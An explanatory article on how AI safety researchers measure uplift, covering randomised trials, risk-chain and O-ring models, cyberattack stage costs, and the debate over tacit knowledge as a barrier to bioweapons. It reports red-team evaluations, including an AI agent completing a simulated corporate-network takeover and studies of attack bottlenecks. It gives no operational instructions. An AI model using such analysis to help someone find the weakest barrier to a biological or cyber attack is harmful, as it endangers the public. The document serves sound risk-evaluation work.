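# Measuring AI uplift when scarce human skills remain the bottleneck

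## What is AI uplift, and what is a human-skill bottleneck?

In AI safety research, uplift is the difference that access to an AI system makes to what a person can achieve, compared with using only other public resources. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without. The method comes from medicine and the social sciences, and many uplift studies concern ordinary work such as programming or customer service. Others examine whether a model that can explain virology or computer intrusion makes its users better able to carry out an attack. Such tasks often need skills that people acquire only through practice. Even excellent advice may therefore bring a person no closer to finishing, though it may also supply the one thing they lacked.

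### Why a model's test score does not measure uplift

Developers most often test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. No user takes part, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", where "end-to-end" means covering the whole task.

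A benchmark score doesn't measure whether a user can ask a useful question, notice a bad answer and act on a good one. It also doesn't measure what the user could have done without the model. A model that answers every question about bread correctly may add nothing for someone who has a good cookbook and can follow it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses this second omission. It defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and recommends measuring people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition is included because comparing people with and without AI doesn't show whether they contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer.

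Uplift also depends on a person's skill with AI, which changes over time. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about them. Uplift could therefore change even if the model and its benchmark score stayed the same.

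The term "uplift" suggests improvement, even though AI sometimes makes no difference or makes people perform worse. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer but keep it because the field has settled on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead uses "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction, and notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" to mean the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Here, uplift means the change in a person's performance from using a model, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

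### The basic trial

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers compare a group that uses AI with a group that doesn't. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign participants to the groups by chance, so that talent, experience and enthusiasm tend to even out. The control group usually has ordinary internet access, and the AI group has the same access plus an AI system. Before the trial begins, the researchers write down which outcome will count as success, and ideally register it publicly, so that they can't look through a dozen measures afterwards and report the most striking result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed this design with 153 novices in a real laboratory.

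The meaning of an uplift result depends on what the control group may use. Paskov and colleagues found that this varies widely: some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide specialist software or access to human experts. The same model could show large uplift over a search engine and none over a patient teacher. Keeping AI away from the control group is also hard. Anyone can open a chatbot at home, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, as one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, adds that search engines now have AI built in, so even participants who follow the rules may get some AI help. If the control group gets help from AI, the measured difference will usually be smaller than the true one.

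### How to read the result

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people who have never baked bread. They randomly assign 100 to a control group, which may use recipes and videos on the internet, and 100 to an AI group, which may also use a chatbot. The researchers decide in advance that a participant succeeds by baking, within a week, one loaf that a judge finds properly risen and cooked through. The judge does not know who baked which loaf. Twenty people succeed in the control group and 30 succeed in the AI group.

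The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI group divided by the success rate in the control group. In this example, that is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a disease, but here the outcome is baking a decent loaf. The percentage-point difference is 30 minus 20, or 10 points, which means ten more successful bakers for every hundred people given the chatbot.

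Both figures are needed because a rise from 2% to 3% also gives a ratio of 1.5, but adds only one baker per hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scales. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has created a new capability. An infinite ratio seems reasonable as a warning but weak as a measurement, since one AI user baking one loaf is enough to produce it.

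The results also depend partly on chance, so another 200 beginners would have given somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. For the bread trial, the interval for the risk ratio is roughly 0.9 to 2.5. In absolute terms, the interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with AI to 22 better. Because the range includes "no difference", researchers would report no statistically significant effect.

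The same interval includes the possibility that the chatbot more than doubles the success rate, so the result does not show that the chatbot doesn't help. To support a claim of no important effect, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then show that the data exclude an effect that large or larger. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for this test, known as equivalence testing, whenever a safety study finds no significant effect.

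Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people in each group will reach significance only about 37% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes roughly 290 people per group, and reaching the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend takes about 480. Larger effects require far fewer people. If AI raised success from 5% to 25%, about 80 people per group would be enough for 95% power. A trial of modest size can therefore be good at ruling out a large effect but poor at detecting a moderate one.

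Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so safety studies should aim for high power and be sparing with statistical corrections that might hide a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a much stricter threshold than usual for new claims about AI's effects, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. For decisions about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues' argument looks stronger, because a stricter threshold makes a real danger easier to miss unless the trial is also larger.

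### Bottlenecks and tacit knowledge

A bottleneck is a step or input whose absence stops the whole task, however well the other steps go. For example, a better recipe won't help a baker who has no oven. The bottleneck may be equipment, an ingredient, a fact or a skill, and it can differ from person to person.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain through practice or from a teacher. A recipe can say that the dough should be smooth and elastic, but a beginner may still be unable to tell when it is. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) make the same comparison for laboratory work in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, since a written procedure does not give its reader a practised scientist's judgement. However, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) call tacit knowledge an umbrella term for any know-how that an experiment needs in *The Myth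 of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on the term too heavily.

A human-skill bottleneck occurs when the missing input is a person's skill. If most failed loaves are ruined during kneading, a chatbot that helps bakers choose better flour will make them happier but will hardly increase the amount of bread they produce.

Some knowledge that people call tacit can still be put into words. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested models with multiple-choice questions about areas where tacit knowledge would be a bottleneck, including troubleshooting questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Every model tested beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. So a model can contain much of what practitioners learn from experience.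 A multiple-choice test can't show whether a novice could use a correct answer to do the physical work correctly.

### Writing, doing and handing over the work

In a written-task study, participants answer questions or write plans, and graders mark them. In a hands-on trial, participants carry out the task and researchers test the result. A written-task study of bread-making would collect recipes but miss the mistakes people make when kneading the dough. Written-task studies are far easier to organise, however. Hong and colleagues report that most public studies with human participants had taken this form, and that the few hands-on laboratory studies were short or had ten participants at most.

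The task in a hands-on trial has to be hard enough to leave room for AI to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers without AI mostly managed the procedure, which left little for AI to add. It recommends measuring success at several points during the task as well as at the end. A study of real weapons work could breach national security law or an international treaty, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

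So far the AI has only given advice. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, much like a bread machine in a kitchen. The machine's owner never needs to learn what good dough feels like, but somebody had to design the machine and somebody still has to fill it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The person making the request needs less practical skill than before, but people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. When all the work happens on a computer, fewer physical steps are left for people, which is one reason to keep the results of cyber trials separate from those of laboratory trials.

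### Why the answer matters

AI developers tie their safeguards to judgements about uplift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to produce certain weapons, and another at models that can substitute for scarce specialists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, where "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do without the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help. Legislators' requests for evidence are more general. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

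Benchmarks at first provided much of the evidence that models were safe, because a model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to be a dangerous tutor. But according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model first matched the institute's PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. In early 2025, according to an account from the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These high scores removed a reason to think the models were safe, but they did not show that the models were dangerous, because nobody knew whether a novice with such a model could do more at the laboratory bench than a novice with a search engine. Finding out required observing people as they attempted the work.

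## Why can removing one bottleneck leave the outcome unchanged?

A novice with a good AI tutor may improve at several parts of a task and still never finish it. One common explanation treats the task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple risk-chain model of biological attacks, in which an actor must pass a number of steps to get from intending harm to causing a biological event. The steps are independent, so passing one doesn't change the odds of passing the next. The chance of completing the whole chain is therefore the chance at each step multiplied together.

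Sandberg and Nelson also assume that the chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with an actor's "power", roughly their resources and ability. Actors far below the level a step demands almost always fail it, and those far above it almost always pass. When some steps are harder than others, an actor may pass many of them easily, so those steps barely reduce the overall chance of success. Sandberg and Nelson therefore find that the hardest step limits an actor most. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) applies the same kind of chain to AI, again with a probability for each step.

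### A worked example

Suppose a task has four steps, A to D. Someone without AI has a 50% chance of completing A, 50% for B, 40% for C and 2% for D. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of completing the whole task, or one success in 500 attempts. The table shows how the overall chance changes when help raises the chance at different steps.

| Help given | A | B | C | D | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
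| None | 50% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Double the chance at A | 100% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Double the chance at D | 50% | 50% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Perfect A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Raise D to 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 5% |

The chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Doubling the chance at A, one of the easy steps, therefore raises the chance of finishing as much as doubling the chance at D, the hardest.

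D has more room to improve than the other steps. The chance of success at A is already 50%, so it can at most double. Someone who became perfect at A, B and C would be ten times as likely to finish but would still fail 49 times out of 50, because the whole chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. The chance of success at D could in principle rise fifty-fold, and raising it only to the level of A would make finishing 25 times as likely.

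The outcome stays exactly the same only if some other step is impossible. A baker with neither an oven nor flour won't produce a loaf after buying an oven. In practice, a second very hard step is enough to hide the improvement. If the chance at C is lowered to 2% as well, the chance of finishing falls to one in 10,000. If AI then removes the difficulty at D completely, the chance rises fifty-fold, to one in 200. But if researchers ran a trial with 100 people in each group, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody in either group finished, and the main result would then show no sign of the improvement. To detect it, they would need to record how far each participant got, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

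### The O-ring model

Economics has a similar model in Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer described production as a series of tasks, any of which can spoil the product if done badly. He defined a worker's skill as the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task, and the value of the output depends on all these shares multiplied together. He also assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones at the same task.

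The multiplication makes the value of one worker's skill depend on everyone else's. An excellent pastry chef is worth more to a restaurant where the other cooks are excellent too, because those cooks ruin fewer meals. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why modest differences in skill can go with large differences in pay.

The same dependence appears in the four-step task. Perfecting A adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of finishing when D succeeds 2% of the time, but 5 points when D succeeds 50% of the time. The same advice about A would therefore produce 25 times as many extra successes among people who can already do the hard step half the time. A trial with beginners may be a poor guide to how much the same model would help people with more practice.

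The order in which help arrives also affects how much each kind appears to add. Suppose early models perfect A, B and C, and a later one raises D to 50%. The early models add 1.8 percentage points between them, and the later one adds 48. In the opposite order, help with D adds only 4.8 points, and the help with A, B and C then adds 45. In a series of trials, most of the gain would seem to come from whichever help came last. Models may therefore have contributed a lot even after a run of disappointing results, because much of their contribution may have no visible effect until the remaining step gets easier. *Leaky Pipelines*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, makes the related point that when people improve several stages of a long process, the remaining stages become a severe bottleneck.

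### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Someone with a one-in-500 chance of completing the four-step task has an 18% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If they can keep their results from A, B and C and repeat only D, fifty tries raise the chance of success at that step from 2% to 64%. How much repetition helps depends on why attempts fail. Bad luck may not recur, but a baker who can't tell when the dough is ready will probably get it wrong tomorrow too, unless they learn from the failures. Repetition is also easier on a computer, which can often rerun a failed step in minutes, than in a laboratory, where a worker may need fresh materials and another week.

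*Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes models of nine cyberattack scenarios. The models separate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance of success at each step. AI could increase the number of successful attacks by bringing in more attackers or letting each one try more often, even if no single attempt became more likely to work.

Multiplying average success rates also underestimates how many people finish when the same people tend to be good at every step. Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and the other half has a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But about 33% of the group would finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half.

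*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes danger thresholds that all AI companies could share, deals with this problem in its model of biological attacks. It defines each probability as the chance that an actor of a given skill level who has already passed the earlier stages will pass the next one. Multiplying these probabilities then gives the exact chance of passing every stage, even if the stages aren't independent. But the estimates are harder to make, because somebody has to judge how people who have cleared three stages would do at the fourth, and there may be hardly any such people to observe.

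A chain can also look more secure than it is because someone can bypass one of its steps. Sandberg and Nelson stress that steps should be hard to bypass as well as difficult. A baker who buys ready-made dough doesn't need to learn kneading, and a person who can skip D in the four-step task has a 10% chance of finishing without learning anything about D. Having several routes through a step has a similar but weaker effect. Anterola and colleagues allow for alternative routes at two of the six stages in their biological model, so an actor fails either stage only if every route fails. With ten independent routes that each have a 2% chance, the chance of passing the stage is about 18%. Using 2% for that stage when multiplying the chances together would make the whole task look much harder than it is.

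The hardest step for a person is also not always the hardest for a person with AI. Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities in early 2026 as "jagged" because leading systems did well at some difficult tasks but failed at others that seemed simpler, such as recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A model might solve D while its user gets stuck at a step nobody had considered a problem.

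Anterola and colleagues still expect the hardest stages to matter most in biology. In their model, some stages mainly require information, and others require materials or practised skill. They argue that even very large help with the informational stages may barely raise the chance of completing the chain while the other stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This is right in percentage points, but by their own formula, doubling the chance of success at an informational stage doubles the chance of completing the chain. The difference matters because the threshold they sketch for biology is a ratio, such as a doubling of the estimated chance of success. A ratio for the whole chain doesn't show which stage the gain came from, so they add a condition that the gain must be concentrated at the stages that now hold actors back. They also expect those stages to become less of a barrier as laboratory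 automation and specialised biological software take over more of the work.

### Looking for the expensive stages of a cyberattack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a method for testing AI on the stages of a cyberattack that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. The paper calls these stages bottlenecks, which is a looser use of the word than a step without which the whole task fails. Such a stage stops attackers who lack the resources for it, but an attacker with enough money and patience may still get through.

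They identified seven typical patterns of attack from records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and of other incidents. To find the expensive stages, they used investigators' reconstructions of real breaches and experts' estimates of each stage's relative cost in past cases. They then selected tests of whether AI could make those stages cheaper. Suitable measures include the time AI saves, how often it succeeds, how easily it can repeat the work against many targets and how much expertise its user still needs.

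Concentrating on these stages makes economic sense because work that takes experts months has tended to restrict complicated attacks to well-resourced groups. If AI made that work cheap, many more people could afford the whole attack, whereas making an already cheap stage cheaper would change little. A model's high score in an isolated hacking exercise doesn't show whether attacks have become more affordable, and it gives defenders little idea of where to spend their money.

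Unlike probabilities of success, the time and money an attack requires add up across its stages. Suppose three stages take one day each and a fourth takes 47. Halving the time for a short stage saves half a day out of 50, while halving the long one saves 23.5 days. The same proportional reduction therefore saves more on a larger item, which makes the case for testing AI on the largest item more straightforward for time and money than for the chance of success. But these savings can also raise the overall chance of success, because an attacker who spends less on each attempt can make more attempts.

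A list of the stages that take attackers the most effort will go out of date as AI changes how much effort each stage takes. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues compare their set of attack patterns to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation, and they intend to keep updating it as attackers adapt. Their results have already aged. An early-2025 Gemini model solved 11 of their 50 hacking challenges, and they concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. By spring 2026, the best models could sometimes carry out an entire simulated attack, which made it possible to compare estimates for separate stages with a measurement of the whole attack.

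### Two estimates of the same chance

Anterola and colleagues report both kinds of figure for one type of attack, the takeover of a company's network. They get the first by multiplying the estimated chances of success for eight stages. Each chance is at least 50%, but the product is 8.4%. The second comes from a test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, or 60%. Anterola and colleagues treat the two figures as estimates of the same quantity, although the second is about seven times the first.

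Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large, even with only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten attempts is about 0.26 to 0.88, so even its lower end is about three times the 0.084 calculated from the stages. An earlier evaluation of the same model recorded three successes in ten. On that result alone, the interval would have been about 0.07 to 0.65, which barely includes 0.084.

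The stage estimates and the test also concern different attacks. The estimates came from a 2025 study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues applied them stage by stage to the network takeover, even though the two attacks are hardest at different stages. To see how much this might matter, they varied the figures for the two stages where AI agents had struggled most in the simulation, and the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12. Arguably, the stage of gaining entry could also be left out because the simulation fixes the route into the network, but that raises the product to only about 0.14.

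The cyber model omits correlation between skills, which could explain more of the gap. If the stage figures are averages over strong and weak attackers, the true chance of completing the chain could be well above their product, but it couldn't exceed 0.50, the chance at the hardest stage. If 0.60 is right, at least one stage estimate must be too low for this model on this test.

That wouldn't be surprising. No model released before 2026 had completed the simulated attack even once, so estimates from 2025 may describe weaker attackers than the agent that took the test. The agent could also use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance on the test kept rising as that limit increased. With that many tokens, an agent may be able to return to a failed step and try something else, which an estimate based on one try at each stage wouldn't account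 for. The figure of 0.60, though, may be too high for attacks on real companies. Anterola and colleagues caution that the test doesn't directly estimate how often actual crimes would succeed.

Modest errors at each stage can produce a sevenfold gap. One of the eight stages has an estimated 100% chance of success, so the uncertainty lies in the other seven. If each of those has a 70% chance, the overall chance is about 8%. If each has a 93% chance, it is about 60%. An expert could easily mistake a 90% chance for a 70% chance, and making that mistake at all seven stages would account for almost the whole gap.

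Anterola and colleagues discuss several of these limitations but don't offer any of them as the cause of the gap, which they call "an open modelling question". Settling it would require stage estimates made specifically for the network takeover, so for now they treat 0.084 as a placeholder. They can leave the question open partly because little in their argument depends on the answer. Their harm calculation uses 0.60, and the lowest threshold they propose for cyber depends on whether a model can complete the whole test. Using 0.084 instead would cut their estimate of the extra harm from this class of attack from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion. The total for all cyberattacks would fall only from about $68 billion to $52 billion, still far above their $1 billion reference point. They present all these sums as illustrations.

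When researchers have measured the whole task, their measurement deserves more weight than an estimate made by multiplying guesses about each stage, at least for the conditions they tested. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no independently repeatable test that covers every stage, and no record of sophisticated modern attacks that could be used to check an estimate. Any figure for the whole task therefore depends on judgements about separate stages, including how likely a beginner is to complete those that require practised manual skill.

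## How hard is tacit skill to acquire?

A beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task depends partly on how long the necessary practical skills take to learn, which biosecurity researchers disagree about. Some think earlier weapons programmes failed because they lacked practical skill, and expect this barrier to remain however much written advice improves. Others think a determined beginner could learn the skills that matter in weeks or months. Both sides call what the beginner lacks tacit knowledge, but they often use the term for different abilities.

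### Where the idea comes from

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to Polanyi's fear that governments would take over the planning of research. The idea implied that only scientists could run science, because part of their knowledge was too personal for a state to possess.

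For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in working laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser suited the study because anyone could tell whether a copy worked. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning places that already had one, or by taking on people who had worked there. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. One group built what it believed was an exact copy, could not make it work and gave up.

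Collins found several reasons why the papers weren't enough. Scientists published early articles mainly to establish that they had been first, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything more. The laboratories with working lasers often didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory struggled to machine a part to the exact shape its source had specified. Another filed the part roughly into shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

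MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to a far larger project. They argued that if all design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the skill. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had thought designing the atomic bomb would be so easy that he advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, which ended up needing several thousand staff.

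Dennis adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Staff at the second US weapons laboratory, set up in 1952, could read everything the first had written down, yet their first two tests failed. Those tests also used unfamiliar materials and techniques, so inexperience wasn't the only possible cause. Soviet scientists had documents from a spy inside the American project and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

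But the Soviet scientists and the second American laboratory did succeed. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, though it will probably cause more early failures, raise the cost and add years. A government can usually tolerate such a delay, but the same lack of skill could stop a small group that has little money and is at constant risk of arrest.

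### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can put into words. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot can pass on only what can be expressed in words or pictures. Jia and colleagues, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divide tacit knowledge more finely, into three kinds.

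Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that usually goes unsaid. An experienced baker may know that one supplier's flour needs less water and never think to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like the feel of kneading, and a learner gets it through practice. Communal tacit knowledge is in how a group works together. The night shift at a bakery may leave the dough in the state the morning shift needs, although no single employee could describe the whole routine.

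Decades after the laser study, Collins produced a similar classification in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. His counterpart to weak knowledge is "relational" knowledge, which is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. He now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. He gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put one heavy component on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the component close to the laser, so they built one too. Nobody had known to write this down, though a single sentence in a paper would have been as useful as the visit.

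Collins's third category, collective knowledge, comes from belonging to a society, unlike the communal knowledge of a team. He doubts that anyone can currently put collective knowledge fully into words. He argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but that judging how much unevenness is acceptable in a loaf depends on what people expect of bread.

Collins also observes that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, so a failed attempt doesn't show which kind was missing. A novice whose laser won't work may need a steadier hand or just one sentence of advice about a wire, and a chatbot could supply only the advice. Much of the dispute about weapons arises because some people attribute failures to a lack of practical skill and others attribute the same failures to missing information.

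### The case from past weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University makes the fullest case for a high barrier in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. She argues that threat assessments focus on whether a group can obtain materials, equipment and scientific documents, although using them is harder.

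Past biological weapons programmes produced poor results for the money they spent. The Soviet Union ran the largest one for about sixty years at an estimated cost of $35 billion. It produced weapons, but its work on a more advanced generation never got past exploration. Iraq worked for twenty years, spent more than $80 million in the last five, and produced ineffective bombs. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that turned to terrorism, spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

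One Soviet case comes close to testing whether written instructions are enough. Scientists at an institute designed a weapon and sent detailed procedures and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the plant needed five years to produce it. Its staff learned what they were missing only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the plant's equipment, local conditions and existing expertise then took three more years of experiments. The staff were professionals with official support and the designers' own documents, so a novice with a chatbot seems much less likely to succeed.

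Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds tacit knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals build up personal knowledge over years, some of it unconscious, and pass it on by working side by side for long periods, during which each may fail to notice what the other has learned. Teams hold communal knowledge that largely disappears when their members separate. Organisations hold knowledge in their habits and in how they divide the work. Since no one person can hold all of this, better teaching for one person doesn't replace a team.

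How a programme is managed determines whether its people can share what they know. Soviet authorities avoided direct links between units of their bioweapons programme so that each person would know as little as possible, and this caused serious trouble when work moved from the laboratory to large-scale production. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo, people who feared punishment for failure reported false results or invented data. A secret programme therefore faces a conflict between hiding its work and learning from its mistakes. In an earlier paper, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded that even a group with the right information and expertise can't be sure of success.

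Her more recent article applies this argument to AI. She argues that people without a grounding in the field can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even flawless instructions don't give them laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a procedure to a new place. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words, but objects when analysts treat that part as the whole. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues more narrowly that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which beginners acquire from a mentor and which neither a model nor its user can get from reading.

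### The case that a beginner can learn enough

Jia and colleagues agree that tacit knowledge exists and that some of it takes years to acquire, but they object to treating it as one barrier. They argue that how hard a skill is to describe is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, since people can pick up some physical skills quickly through practice. They instead arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

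| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that critics who group all tacit skills together make the easy ones seem as difficult as the hard ones. Training material for the basic techniques is widely available, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Jia and colleagues point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that around 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Amateurs, including teenagers, have done successful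 experiments at home.

These figures show that many people can learn basic laboratory work. The conclusion about weapons also assumes that the simplest route to serious misuse requires only basic skills. If it does, the years it takes to develop expert judgement offer little protection, because an attacker would not need that judgement. If the simplest route requires more than basic skills, very few people may be able to cause serious harm, even if many have those skills.

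Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, arguing that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. In a June 2025 version, they call it a mistaken assumption that biological weapons require such knowledge. They ask how much of what makes a technical project succeed people can put into words, whereas Jia and colleagues ask how long each skill takes to learn.

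Their answer draws partly on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did difficult chemical work and built a bomb. From this case and earlier efforts to document laboratory procedures, they identify elements of success that a language model can describe. They then question three models from 2024 about a demanding biological procedure and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

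The Norwegian case shows that someone can teach himself dangerous practical work, but it is a single case, and people know about it because he succeeded. He also worked with chemicals, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument relies heavily on the unpredictability of living material. The conversations with the models, like a benchmark score, show what a model can write but not what a beginner could do with it. The bomber's success is evidence that practical barriers can be low, but because he managed without a chatbot, it doesn't show how much AI lowers them.

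In 2014, Revill and Jefferson took a position between these two, arguing that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Equipment can also reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", but now it buys a machine and trains people to use it. Beginners can therefore quickly learn to do a step that once took years of practice, even though they are no more skilful than before. The automated AutoDNA laboratory takes this further, although Turner notes that its demonstrations involved no cells or animals and did not establish that novices could use it for dangerous work.

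### How well each case holds up

The histories are strong evidence that documents and money don't guarantee a weapon. They are much weaker evidence about the role of practical skill, because each programme had several problems at once. Aum Shinrikyo's members lacked experience, but some also invented results to avoid punishment. The Soviet programme had thousands of trained people, but its organisation kept them from talking to one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the threat of an inspection or a police visit could make a programme halt work, move its equipment or destroy records. Any one of these problems might have caused a programme to fail even if everyone in it had been highly skilled.

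Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own explanation is largely about organisation, so her book gives only limited support to people who cite it as proof that beginners can't master laboratory techniques. How far her explanation applies to a small group is also uncertain. A few people in one room can talk freely and don't have to coordinate hundreds of sites, but they have fewer kinds of expertise between them, and she argues that a weapon needs different skills at each stage of development.

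The standard of success also matters. State programmes wanted weapons that an army could store and use reliably, so a programme could fail by that standard even after producing something dangerous. Jia and colleagues are concerned with the least a person would have to do to cause serious harm. We can't infer from the history of state programmes how difficult that would be. Aum Shinrikyo is a more relevant case because it wanted to kill people and had no military specifications to meet, but it is only one group.

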